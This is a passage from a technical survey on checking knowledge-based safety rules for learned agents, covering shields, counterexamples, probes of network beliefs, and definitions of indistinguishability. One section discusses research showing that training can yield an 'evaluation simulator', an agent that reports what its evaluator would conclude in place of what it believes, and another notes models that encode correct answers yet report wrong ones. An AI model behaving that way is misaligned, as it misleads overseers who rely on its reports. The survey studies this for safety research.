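Le and colleagues acknowledge that a graph without violations doesn't show that the policy is safe, because the recordings may not cover the dangerous situations. They therefore added a search that starts from risky states, pushes them towards unfamiliar regions and runs the policy from there. They tested it on Navigation2, a maze and a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each environment, while the search found 86 in Navigation2 and 94 in the maze. They then added a shield, which switches to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high. With the shield, Storm found no violations in Navigation2 or the maze, but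 the search still found 57 and 63 respectively.

The search counts a violation when the estimated risk passes a threshold, whether or not the agent actually hits something. It also alters states directly, and the published algorithm doesn't check whether the agent could ever reach the altered states.

The graph's fidelity was also modest. Its nodes preserved the policy's action in 83% of cases in Navigation2, 51% in the maze and 37% in insulin dosing. With k-means clustering, a simpler way of grouping states, the figures were 60%, 36% and 25%, and Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none elsewhere. Le and colleagues nevertheless hold that a violation in the graph proves the policy unsafe. This seems too strong, because a path through the graph can join pieces of different runs into a sequence that no single run would follow. One would have to replay the path in the trained agent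 to check whether the violation is real.

They also prove that their combined method misses violations with only a small probability δ. But the proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a node already marked as risky, which is much of what an analyst would want to establish.

A check of knowledge on such a graph could wrongly pass or wrongly fail, so neither result would be reliable. If the recordings contain no motionless person, the robot appears to know more than it does, as it would if a modeller had forgotten that people can stand still. If the tree groups an empty room with an occupied one, the graph may contain an alternative that can't occur, which makes the robot appear to know less than it does.

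A proven bound on the smaller model's error may not help in checking claims about what an agent knows. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) extracts a Markov chain by following a model's outputs forward and dropping branches below a probability threshold, and it proves a bound on the resulting error. This works for rules about probabilities, but the alternative situation that refutes a claim to knowledge may be very improbable and lie on a dropped branch.

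### Counterexamples that are sets of paths

If a rule limits the probability of an accident, one run is usually not enough to show that the rule fails. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, give a definition for rules of the form "the probability of never reaching a bad state is greater than α". A counterexample is a finite set R of finite paths such that every path in R reaches a bad state and

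P(R) > 1 − α,

where P(R) is the probability that a run starts with one of these paths. Storm finds such a set by adding the most probable paths first until their total is large enough.

Suppose that the person in the room may stop in any of ten places, and that each of the ten resulting runs has a probability of 0.01. Under policy A, the robot then enters an occupied room with a probability of 0.1. If the rule allows at most 0.05, a counterexample needs six of these runs, whereas any one of them is enough to refute the knowledge claim "K clear". A rule that the robot may enter only if it is at least 95% sure that the room is clear would combine the two ideas. Its counterexample would need enough situations in which the room is occupied to make up more than 5% of the total probability of the situations with the robot's local state.

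Chakraborty and colleagues use these sets of paths to learn controllers for partially observable problems. L* builds a candidate controller, using a planning program to supply the action to take after each history, and Storm checks the candidate. If the candidate fails, the algorithm searches the counterexample's paths for a point where the controller and the planner choose different actions, and L* uses that point to improve the controller.

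In their example, a robot on a grid four cells wide sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It must stay on the grid and avoid bad cells with a probability above 0.7. The first controller has a single node and always moves right. The counterexample is a single path of four successful moves that takes the robot off the grid. Its probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is more than the permitted 0.3. The next controller has four nodes, so it can count three moves to the right before moving up and down between two safe cells. It succeeds with a probability of at least 0.9³, or about 0.73.

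The controllers in the experiments ranged from 2 or 3 nodes to 356, and one with 356 nodes is too large to read as an explanation. The method also slowed down as the number of possible observations grew. In a card game where the player must work out which card is duplicated, it solved the four-card version but not the five-card one.

People need some structure to use a large set of paths. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) arranges paths as a tree to explain why a shield blocks an action. In one example, an agent at position 3 is approaching an object at position 7. If it keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps. The tree assumes that the agent takes the safest available actions after the blocked one, so it explains the shield's decision, not what the trained policy would have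 done.

Chakraborty and colleagues run the same controller that Storm checked, so it has to obey the rule but doesn't have to match the planner. Hudák and colleagues can do the same with controllers extracted from recurrent networks, and they report that these controllers often perform about as well as the networks. This is probably the best use of extraction for someone who is free to replace the network. But similar performance doesn't imply the same actions or memory, so a counterexample found in the controller explains only the controller's violation. The original network may have failed for a different reason or not at all.

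## Requiring the agent's beliefs to be represented inside it

Suppose the robot enters a room and finds a person standing still, who was walking about a moment earlier. This could have happened in at least four ways:

- The microphone missed the sound of walking, so the information never arrived.
- The robot heard the noise, but its network has no memory and lost it.
- The network kept the noise in its memory, but its choice of action didn't depend on it.
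- The network remembered the noise and took the later silence to mean that the person had left.

In each case, a check of ascribed knowledge shows that the robot entered without knowing that the room was clear. But the repairs are different: a better microphone, a network with memory, more training for the policy, or a change in how the robot interprets silence. Comparing what the robot knows given its whole history with what it knows given its memory would show whether the noise arrived and whether the network kept it. It wouldn't show whether the robot was unsure and went in anyway or was sure and wrong, because ascribed knowledge can't be false, so both cases count as not knowing.

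The best argument for requiring stored beliefs is that they help an engineer diagnose a violation. Ascribed knowledge covers what the agent could have known, but the engineer also needs to know what the agent took to be true. Similarly, an accident investigator wants to know what the pilot believed as well as what the instruments showed.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong et al., 2026) documents failures of this kind in language-model agents that do household tasks in a text simulation. In one example, an agent sees a knife, then reasons that it still has to find one and goes searching. The observation is still in its input, so under perfect recall it knows where the knife is. Wang and colleagues collected 100 such cases and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact at three moments. They measured belief as the model's preference for "yes" over "no", minus the same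 preference when it saw the question without any history. Before the relevant action, the belief was close to neutral. After the action, but before the agent saw the result, the belief was strong and wrong. After the agent saw the result, the belief was slightly better but still wrong.

When the researchers added a description of the true state to the input, the measured belief became correct and the agents succeeded more often. This supports the diagnosis of a false belief but doesn't prove it, because the added text repeated information the agents had overlooked and may have helped only by making it more prominent.

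### Programs with explicit beliefs

The most direct way to meet the demand is to write the agent so that its beliefs are items in a list. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs do this. They also contain goals, and plans such as "if you believe there is an obstacle, stop". Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a BDI program for the high-level decisions of a satellite or vehicle and leave continuous control to a separate component. They replace the safety rule

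□ ¬bad with □ B ¬bad,

where □ means "always" and B "the agent believes". They argue that the most important thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. This is also what one would ask of a human operator with the same information.

The analyst first works out which perceptions the program can receive. The model checker then runs the program on every combination of them, in every order. Whenever the formula mentions a belief, the checker looks it up in the agent's list.

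In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes a vehicle with one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is a path. The rule requires it to try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. If the programmer gave the plans the wrong priority, the vehicle breaks the rule when it holds both beliefs. The counterexample includes both the vehicle's belief that there was an obstacle and its choice to follow the path, so an engineer can see immediately that perception worked and the priority is wrong. One run is enough to show this, because a stored belief is a fact about the current state and doesn't depend on what happens in other runs.

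Checking every combination of perceptions takes a long time. For a cruise control with four possible perceptions, one check took 32 minutes and covered 4,906 states. Dennis then assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once, which reduced the check to about 8 minutes and 1,677 states. A wrong assumption could hide a failure, so a monitor checks for violations of these assumptions while the vehicle runs. In a simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor correctly raised a warning.

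The serious weakness is that a rule about beliefs can be too easy to satisfy. A robot that believes the room is clear after any quiet reading obeys the rule "enter only if you believe that the room is clear", but it still walks in on the person in run 2. Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees cover the agent's decisions but not the effects on the world. For those effects, they rely on a separate analysis of the control system.

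The two notions work better together. The robot's original rule, "enter → K clear", follows from two others:

enter → B clear, and B clear → K clear.

If the robot enters without believing the room is clear, its decision rule is at fault. If it believes the room is clear but doesn't know it, the fault lies in its sensors, its memory or the way it forms beliefs. This division follows from the definitions and isn't a published method, but it would supply much of the diagnostic information that a counterexample lacks when knowledge is only ascribed to the agent. It requires a list of the agent's beliefs, though, and a trained network doesn't come with one.

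### Learning agents with an explicit epistemic state

A designer can instead supply the beliefs and let the agent learn only how to act on them. *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) tries this in a version of the Wumpus World, a standard puzzle in artificial intelligence. The agent has to cross a 7 × 7 grid with two monsters on unknown cells. It dies if it enters a monster's cell, but it can smell a monster from an adjacent cell.

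The agent stores explicit beliefs about its position and about which visited cells smell. It also has implicit beliefs, which are whatever follows logically from the explicit ones together with background knowledge, such as the number of monsters. A shield blocks any move into a cell unless the agent implicitly believes that the cell contains no monster. To test this, the shield asks a SAT solver whether

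(explicit beliefs ∧ background knowledge) → no monster there

is true in all circumstances. The agent learns which of the remaining moves to make by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

Engesser and colleagues trained each version of the agent ten times, for 30,000 episodes. The shielded agent never ran into a monster and had the best overall score, but it took more steps to reach the goal. When a move is blocked, the solver can explain why by supplying an arrangement of monsters that fits the agent's beliefs and puts one in the cell the agent tried to enter.

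However, such an arrangement may not be possible. Engesser and colleagues' list of background knowledge omits the fact that a cell where the agent has survived contains no monster, so an observer could credit the agent with knowledge it can't deduce. Conversely, an agent with false background knowledge would deduce false beliefs. Explicit beliefs make both gaps visible, but somebody still has to compare them with what the agent could have known.

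The Wumpus agent's beliefs are sentences. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) instead track the set of states the world could be in, given everything the agent has observed and done. Model checkers use the same kind of set for perfect-recall knowledge. The shield allows an action only if the agent will still be able to avoid the bad states permanently and eventually reach its goal, whatever it observes next. After "noise, quiet", the shield would keep the robot outside, and the state with the motionless person would explain why.

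Carr and colleagues tested this on six tasks, such as evading a faster robot. These are the average numbers of violations for one learning algorithm trained for 5,000 episodes:

| Condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly removed | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually removed | 27 | 5 |

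Some agents also received the set of possible states as an input, without a shield, and still made unsafe choices. An agent can thus have an accurate and explicit account of what it knows and fail to act on it. The shield prevented unsafe choices through its rule connecting the set to the allowed actions.

The zeros in the table depend on a model of the environment that includes everything that can happen, though it can leave out the probabilities. The method can also require a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of situations that look alike. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits the size of the sets by combining smaller shields. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) deals with perception whose error rates engineers know only from limited data.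 It computes bounds on the beliefs the agent could reach and allows only actions that are acceptable throughout those bounds. Guaranteeing that the bounds cover every reachable belief takes a lot of computation, while a version based on sampling takes less but can miss some beliefs.

In all these systems, the shield's beliefs explain why it blocked an action, but the network's choice among the allowed actions may not depend on those beliefs. Newer architectures try to make the network compute its actions from the beliefs. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) replaces an unstructured memory vector with an estimate μ and its uncertainty Σ, and the policy receives only this pair as input. Xiao tested a simplified version on a task in which the agent receives noisy signals of a hidden label and can either wait for more signals or guess the label.

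With the explicit belief, average return was 0.919, against 0.924 with an ordinary recurrent summary. On signals noisier than any in training, it was 0.650 against 0.643. With three training runs per model, these differences are too small to distinguish from variation between runs. When Xiao also trained the pair to match the correct probabilities, return on the noisier signals fell to 0.634. The explicit belief lowered return little, if at all, on this toy task, but there is no evidence yet that making it more accurate improves the policy.

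Wang and colleagues got larger gains by having their language-model agents write out their beliefs. At each step, the agent predicts the result of its last action, compares the prediction with what it observes, and writes an updated description of the world before acting. This raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar science tasks. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2 gained between 0.7 and 8 percentage points. A counterexample from such an agent could include the written belief, but an engineer would still have to check that the action depended on it.

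### Reading beliefs from a trained network

If the network already exists, the remaining option is to look for beliefs inside it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found early evidence that beliefs can be found there. They trained recurrent networks by Q-learning on tasks where they could compute or approximate the correct belief, meaning the probability of each state given the agent's history. They then estimated the mutual information between this belief and the network's hidden state, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

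In one task, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the far end of a corridor and has to remember it. With a corridor of length 50, the hidden state could carry at most 6.67 bits about the belief, and the best networks reached about 6.5. No network with less than 5 bits got the maximum return. When Lambrechts and colleagues added variables irrelevant to the task, the networks' information about those variables fell during training, while their information about the relevant ones rose.

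So training seems to produce something like a belief about the things that matter for reward. This is a limitation for safety because a rule may concern something the reward ignores. If nobody penalised the robot for disturbing people, its network might discard information about them. The study also measured only correlation, and didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the actions changed.

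*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes among the information a system contains, the information its decisions use, and the information available when it assesses itself. Agolli cites a study by Orgad and colleagues, who trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect a language model's wrong answers. On one dataset, the probe scored 0.85 and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could also encode the correct answer but consistently give a wrong one.

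This complicates the diagnosis of the agent that overlooked the knife. Wang and colleagues measured belief through the model's answers, but a probe might have found the knife's location in the model's internal activity. In that case, the information would have been present, but the model would have failed to use it both when answering and when searching.

### When a readable feature is a belief

The main objection to probing is that a thorough enough search can find many things in a large network, including information that doesn't affect what the agent does. If a network that follows policy A still stores the first reading, a probe could recover it perfectly. An engineer who then reported that "the robot believed that someone had been in the room" would be explaining the action with something that played no part in it.

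One reply is to set a higher standard for what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Applied to a feature that supposedly represents "the room is clear", they come to roughly this:

- **Accuracy:** the feature is usually right in situations where the robot has good information.
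- **Coherence:** it fits with related features, so the robot doesn't treat "clear" and "occupied" as both likely.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the feature works for other rooms and other kinds of claim.
- **Use:** the robot's behaviour depends on the feature.

Herrmann and Levinstein hold that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. Many structures in a network can satisfy the usual coherence tests at least approximately, so other criteria have to narrow down the candidates. Uniformity comes in degrees, and it matters because a probe that works only on the data used to fit it can't reveal beliefs in new situations. According to Agolli, the probes of Orgad and colleagues transferred poorly from one dataset to another, so they would do badly on uniformity.

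A feature can explain a violation only if the robot uses it to choose its actions. The natural test is to change the feature from "clear" to "occupied", leave everything else alone, and see whether the robot stays out. The feature also has to be right often enough in ordinary cases to show what it represents, so that its errors can be treated as evidence of false beliefs. A probe that always matched the truth would be useless, because the engineer is looking for those false beliefs.

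Another objection is that an agent may not have a single set of beliefs. Agolli imagines an agent that reaches 1,000 conclusions and receives a credible warning about each, although 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. An internal signal of soundness leads it to keep 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the others. The agent can't access that signal when it assesses its own conclusions, and it would reject all 140 if it relied on the warnings alone. If each sound conclusion kept earns a point and each unsound one loses a point, the agent scores 50. Forcing it to act only on the beliefs it endorses would lower its score to 0.

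The example is hypothetical, and Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured such a signal. But it is a reason not to assume that the belief an agent reports is the one that guides its actions. An engineer can record both beliefs and treat a disagreement between them as a finding.

### Training an agent to report its beliefs

Training an agent on its behaviour alone can't guarantee that it will answer a question like "is the room clear?" honestly, though this might seem easier than requiring its beliefs to be represented inside it. Researchers call the problem of getting such honest answers eliciting latent knowledge, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this limit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

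A causal model describes the world, and the agent has its own, possibly mistaken, model of the world. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's model, given what the agent observes. The assumptions are that the agent and developers divide the world into the same variables, that questions are unambiguous, and that the agent isn't mistaken about its own observations. An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in the world's probabilities. The developers reward answers that an evaluator judges correct, but the evaluator can't directly observe everything the questions are about.

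Friedl and colleagues show that, in suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers rewards honesty. But an agent trained this way may not be honest outside training. Suppose a person checks the robot's answers with a camera that covers most of the room, and during training everyone stands in view. The robot can earn full reward either by reporting its own best guess or by reporting what someone watching the camera would conclude. Later a person stands behind the door, where the camera can't see them, but the robot hears them. An honest robot answers "occupied", while a robot that reports what the camera watcher would conclude, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, answers "clear".

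They prove two things about this situation:

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour one robustly capable agent over another may produce the simulator.

The second result shows that anyone who relies on reported beliefs risks a misleading diagnosis, but it doesn't measure how large that risk is. The counterexample would show the robot believing the room was clear, and an engineer might replace a microphone that had worked correctly.

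The proof does not rule out methods that examine the network's internals to select honest agents over simulators, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using interpretability for feedback. This makes tests of belief representations more important, but the problem can remain if the same evaluator labels the data for a probe, because the probe may find the feature for what the evaluator would say instead of the one for what is true.

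### World models in capable agents

Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion, because they show that capable agents must contain knowledge of their environment that an outsider can extract. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends an earlier result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world. The result applies to agents that, for some δ below ½, achieve each goal in a large family with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

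Suppose we want the probability p that action a leads from state s to state s′. We offer the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways:

- start with action L, then reach s′ on at most k of the next n occasions when it takes a in s; or
- start with action R, then reach s′ on more than k of them.

A capable agent will usually start with the action that goes with the likelier outcome. If k is small, that is R, and if k is large, it is L. The point at which its preference switches is close to pn, so dividing by n gives an estimate of p. Cifuentes proves that the error is at most

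√(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

(The L in the formula is a number, not the action.) For p = 0.35 and δ = 0.2, this bound is about 0.23 when n = 20 and 0.016 when n = 2,000.

The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, and after the first action the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It therefore needs to know the probabilities but not where it is. Cifuentes points out that the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

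Cifuentes shows that an observer can recover the world's probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues the goals it is given. This does not conflict with the impossibility result, because Friedl and colleagues ask whether training makes the agent's answers honest, and an agent with an excellent world model can use it to predict the evaluator. They make a similar point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. That theorem shows that robustly capable agents learn the causal structure of their environment, but it assumes that the agent's goal is fixed and known.

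The world-model theorems also do not show that an agent stores the beliefs a diagnosis needs. They treat the agent as a black box, so they would apply equally to a huge table that lists the right first action for every goal and has no identifiable part representing the world. The theorems also concern how the world generally behaves, not what the agent believes at a given moment. A robot could accurately estimate how often people stand still but be wrong about whether someone is standing in this room.

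## Which situations should count as indistinguishable to a learned agent?

Anyone who checks the rule "always, if enter then K clear" has to decide which situations the robot can't tell apart, whether they check the trained network itself or an automaton extracted from it. If the robot has explicit beliefs, the same decision determines whether those beliefs amount to knowledge. For the robot outside the room, it changes the verdict:

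| Run | Policy A, latest reading | Policy A, perfect recall | Policy B, latest reading | Policy B, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (quiet, quiet; empty) | breaks the rule | enters, knowing | breaks the rule | enters, knowing |
| 2 (noise, quiet; occupied) | breaks the rule | breaks the rule | stays out | stays out |
| 3 (noise, noise; occupied) | stays out | stays out | stays out | stays out |
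| 4 (noise, quiet; empty) | breaks the rule | breaks the rule | stays out | stays out |

The two definitions disagree only about run 1. Policy A fails in runs 2 and 4 under both. As Halpern and Moses point out in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, perfect recall gives an agent at least as much knowledge of plain facts as any other choice of local state. So if a policy breaks "enter only if you know" under perfect recall, it also breaks it under every other choice. For a rule that forbids knowledge, a policy that passes under perfect recall also passes under every other choice.

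At the opposite extreme, the local state could be the same in every situation. The agent would then know only what is true throughout the system, and the robot could never know that the room was clear.

### How the definition affects the repair

If a designer uses latest-reading knowledge and keeps the microphone, only a policy that never enters will pass. Entering after a final "quiet" breaks the rule because of run 2, and entering after a final "noise" breaks it because of run 3. So the designer needs a sensor that responds differently to a motionless person and an empty room.

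Under perfect recall, the counterexample for policy A consists of runs 4 and 2, because the robot hears noise and then quiet in both. The designer can fix the violation by making the robot stay out after that sequence. The resulting policy, B, uses the first reading and needs no new sensor. A better sensor would still help, because policy B keeps the robot out of an empty room in run 4.

A designer who sees runs 1 and 2 in full might notice that their first readings differ, and add memory even though the check used latest-reading knowledge. But the repaired robot would still fail that check in run 1, although it never enters an occupied room, because the check's definition of knowledge is at fault. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) describes a condition from game theory that a player can't take different actions at positions she can't distinguish. Latest-reading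 knowledge violates this condition here, because it treats runs 1 and 2 as indistinguishable even though policy B enters in run 1 and stays out in run 2.

Moses's rule of thumb, that the local state should contain the information the agent may use, therefore rules out latest-reading knowledge for policy B but not perfect recall for policy A, because an agent may ignore information it has. In run 1, the robot has heard two quiet readings, which only an empty room produces, but it would also have entered if the first reading had been noise. Run 1 is fine if the safety rule means that the robot must have enough evidence when it enters, but it is a harmless violation if the rule means that the robot must enter because of that evidence. The formula "enter → K clear" requires only that the robot has the knowledge when it acts, so the choice of local state has to settle which meaning applies.

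### Using the network's own memory

The network's memory looks like a natural compromise, since it leaves out whatever the network has discarded. But it can give a surprising result. Let noise be 1 and quiet be 0, and suppose that at the moment of decision a network's memory is

h = 0.01o₁ + o₂,

where o₁ and o₂ are the first and second readings. The robot enters if h is below 0.5.

| Run | Memory | Action | Knows the room is clear if memories must be equal | Knows the room is clear if memories within 0.05 count as the same |
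|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | enters | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.01 | enters | no | no |
| 3 | 1.01 | stays out | no | no |
| 4 | 0.01 | enters | no | no |

This network follows policy A. If only equal memories count as indistinguishable, then in run 1 the robot knows that the room is clear, because no other run ends with a memory of exactly 0. Yet the first reading has no effect on what the robot does, because changing that reading moves the memory by only 0.01, and the memory would have to rise by 0.5 to keep the robot outside.

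Testing memories for exact equality can thus give the same verdicts as perfect recall. If the network keeps multiplying its memory by 0.01 and adding each new reading, every past reading occupies its own pair of decimal places. With unlimited precision, a single number would hold the entire history, even though the robot acted only on the latest reading. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, enough for roughly eight readings after a noise.

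Fagin and colleagues point out that perfect recall needs at least as many local states as there are sequences to remember, which makes it unreasonable over long periods. A recurrent network with 64 memory units of 32 bits each has at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ memory states, so after more than 2,048 binary readings, some different histories must lead to the same state. This is a weak restriction for a robot that decides after two readings.

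Exact equality also makes knowledge depend on engineering details that don't affect behaviour. Suppose an engineer stores the memory in 8 bits, with values spaced evenly from 0 to 1.01. The values are about 0.004 apart, so 0 and 0.01 remain different and the robot knows that the room is clear in run 1. With 4 bits, the values are about 0.07 apart, so both memories are stored as 0 and the robot no longer knows that the room is clear. The robot takes the same actions in all four runs either way.

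Exact equality is still useful because it shows what information a new decision rule could use, although it doesn't show what the present rule uses. If the designer lowers the threshold for entering from 0.5 to 0.005, the robot enters only in run 1 and so follows policy B, with no new sensor or extra memory. This works because the network has kept the information it needs and only the final decision ignores it, as exact equality correctly shows. With the 4-bit memory this repair would fail, and exact equality would show that too.

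### When close memories count as the same

For this network, treating memories within 0.05 of each other as indistinguishable gives the same verdicts as latest-reading knowledge. Ignoring such small differences seems reasonable, but closeness is not transitive. For example, 0 is close to 0.04 and 0.04 is close to 0.08, but 0 is not close to 0.08. The usual definition of K instead treats two situations as indistinguishable when the agent has the same local state in both, and that relation is transitive.

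Suppose three reachable situations have the memories 0, 0.04 and 0.08, and the room is occupied only in the last. At 0, the robot considers only the first two situations possible, so it knows that the room is clear. At 0.04 it considers all three possible, so it doesn't know this. Two standard laws then fail:

- **Kp → KKp** (an agent that knows something knows that it knows it). At 0, the robot knows that the room is clear, but it can't rule out being at 0.04, where it wouldn't know this.
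- **¬Kp → K¬Kp** (an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't). At 0.04, the robot doesn't know that the room is clear, but it can't rule out being at 0, where it would know.

According to Fagin and colleagues, the first law corresponds to transitivity. The second corresponds to the Euclidean property: if the agent considers two situations possible from a third, it also considers each possible from the other. Whatever the robot knows is still true, because every memory is close to itself.

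This affects safety rules that mention knowledge about knowledge, such as "call for help if you know that you don't know whether the room is clear". Under the standard laws, the robot must call whenever it doesn't know whether the room is clear. With closeness, the robot at 0.04 doesn't know whether the room is clear, but it also doesn't know that it doesn't know, so the rule doesn't require it to call. The four-run network avoids this problem only because its memories form two tight groups, one at 0 and 0.01 and the other at 1.01.

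Counting close memories as indistinguishable also means that the robot can act differently in situations it supposedly can't tell apart. Memories of 0.48 and 0.52 are within 0.05 of each other, but the robot enters the room at 0.48 and stays out at 0.52. If the room is empty at 0.48 and occupied at 0.52, both actions are right, but the check still reports a violation because the robot entered without knowing that the room was empty.

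Dividing the memories into fixed intervals restores transitivity, but, as with quantised memory, two nearly equal values may fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Linking memories through chains of close neighbours avoids boundaries. However, if the reachable memories are spread evenly, a chain may join all of them, and the robot then knows almost nothing.

A better approach is to ask why small differences should be ignored. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* argues that indistinguishability can remain transitive if one carefully models both the uncertainty in perception and when an agent reports that two things are indistinguishable. For a network, this suggests including any real noise in the model and then requiring exact equality. Suppose that noise shifts the robot's memory by up to 0.02 in either direction. A memory of 0.005 can then occur in both run 1 and run 2, so the robot doesn't know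 that the room is clear. A memory of −0.015 can occur only in run 1, so a robot with that memory does know. Engineers can measure the noise, but they have to guess a threshold such as 0.05. If the network runs without noise, however, this approach is the same as requiring exact equality in the original model.

If the network ignores some differences between memories, we can group memories that lead to the same actions whatever readings follow. Minimising an extracted automaton does this. The resulting relation is transitive, needs no threshold and puts 0 and 0.01 together. However, the analyst has to show that no later readings would make the network act differently for two memories in the same group, which is difficult for a large network.

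### Knowledge as a description by an observer

These definitions conflict partly because K is an observer's description of the agent. Fagin and colleagues don't assume the agent can answer questions based on this knowledge, and they think the appropriate notion of knowledge depends on the application. So perfect recall may be appropriate for checking whether the sensors supply enough information, but not for explaining what a network did with that information.

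Even a well-chosen local state leaves the problem of logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows. Fagin and colleagues emphasise that this holds however one defines which situations the agent considers possible. If p is true in all of those situations and p implies q, then q is true in all of them too.

For example, suppose the robot receives an encrypted photograph of the room, and only one photograph could have produced that message. In the ascribed sense, the robot knows what the photograph shows, even if it has no key and would need centuries to decrypt it. A check of ascribed knowledge would therefore let it enter.

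In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Tao and Zhang report in *Logic of Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* (2025) that the system detected her six seconds before the crash but classified her as an unknown object. It didn't determine that it needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact. If the car's local state contains the raw sensor data, and only a pedestrian could have produced those data, the car knew that a pedestrian was there. If the local state contains only the classification, the car probably didn't know.

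Tao and Zhang propose a logic with two relations between situations, one for knowledge and a narrower one for what the agent recognises. The narrower relation can leave out possibilities, including the actual one, so it can represent a failure of recognition. But it can't represent a network that has forgotten part of its history, because that would require adding possibilities.

### Knowledge that the agent can compute

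Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, reply to logical omniscience by making the agent's reasoning part of its local state. They split the local state into an algorithm A and data d. Given a formula p and the data, the algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent doesn't know p, and "?" means that it can't work out whether it knows. Then

X p is true exactly when A(p, d) = "Yes".

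The owner of a decryption key can have algorithmic knowledge of an encrypted message's content because they have an efficient algorithm for reading it. Someone without the key has only ascribed knowledge.

The algorithm has to be part of the agent's local state because otherwise any agent would count as having a correct one. In any situation, either "always answer Yes" or "always answer No" gives the right answer, but an agent that doesn't know which to use can't rely on either.

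An algorithm can also be wrong. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it answers "Yes" only when K p is true and "No" only when K p is false, and complete if it never answers "?". An algorithm that always answers "?" is sound but useless. If an algorithm is both sound and complete, X and K agree. In practice, the algorithm needs to be complete only for the questions in the agent's program, in the situations where they come up.

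Like a rule about stored beliefs, "enter → X clear" is easy to satisfy with an unsound algorithm. Policy A satisfies it in every run if the algorithm returns "Yes" to "is the room clear?" whenever the last reading is "quiet". If the robot's data contain both readings, an algorithm that returns "Yes" after two quiet readings and "No" otherwise is sound and complete at the moment of decision, and policy B enters only when this algorithm returns "Yes".

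Algorithmic knowledge is a good way to exclude the encrypted photograph, but we still have to choose a local state, because soundness depends on K. Most trained policies output actions instead of answers, so the analyst also has to decide what counts as the algorithm. If we treat "enter" as the answer "Yes", every policy automatically satisfies "enter → X clear". Checking whether those answers are sound means checking "enter → K clear", which is the rule we started with.

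### Treating the network as if it had beliefs

Another approach starts from how the memory changes. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when we can interpret a machine as if it had beliefs and goals. They require the interpretation to fit the machine's internal workings, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating something as an agent when this helps us predict its behaviour.

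An interpretation map ψ assigns a probability distribution over hidden states of the world to each memory state m. When an input i changes the memory from m to m′, the new belief has to be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

ψ(s′ | m′) = Σₛ κ(s′, i | s, a) ψ(s | m) / Σₛ,ₛ″ κ(s″, i | s, a) ψ(s | m).

Here a is the machine's action, and κ is the probability that the world moves from hidden state s to s′ and produces the input i, under the model we attribute to the machine. The machine's actions must also be the best ones for some reward, given these beliefs. The map may assign the same belief to several memory states, so it can ignore differences in memory without a threshold.

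The interpretation has to be consistent, but it needn't be correct, because the attributed model may differ from the real world, so more than one interpretation can fit. For example, at least two fit the network with h = 0.01o₁ + o₂, if we count the time step as part of its state. Staying out is worth 0 in both.

| | Interpretation 1 | Interpretation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed model | People come and go at random between readings | The four runs are equally likely |
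| Chance of a person after "quiet, quiet" | 5% | 0% |
| Chance of a person after "noise, quiet" | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of a person after "noise, noise" | 60% | 100% |
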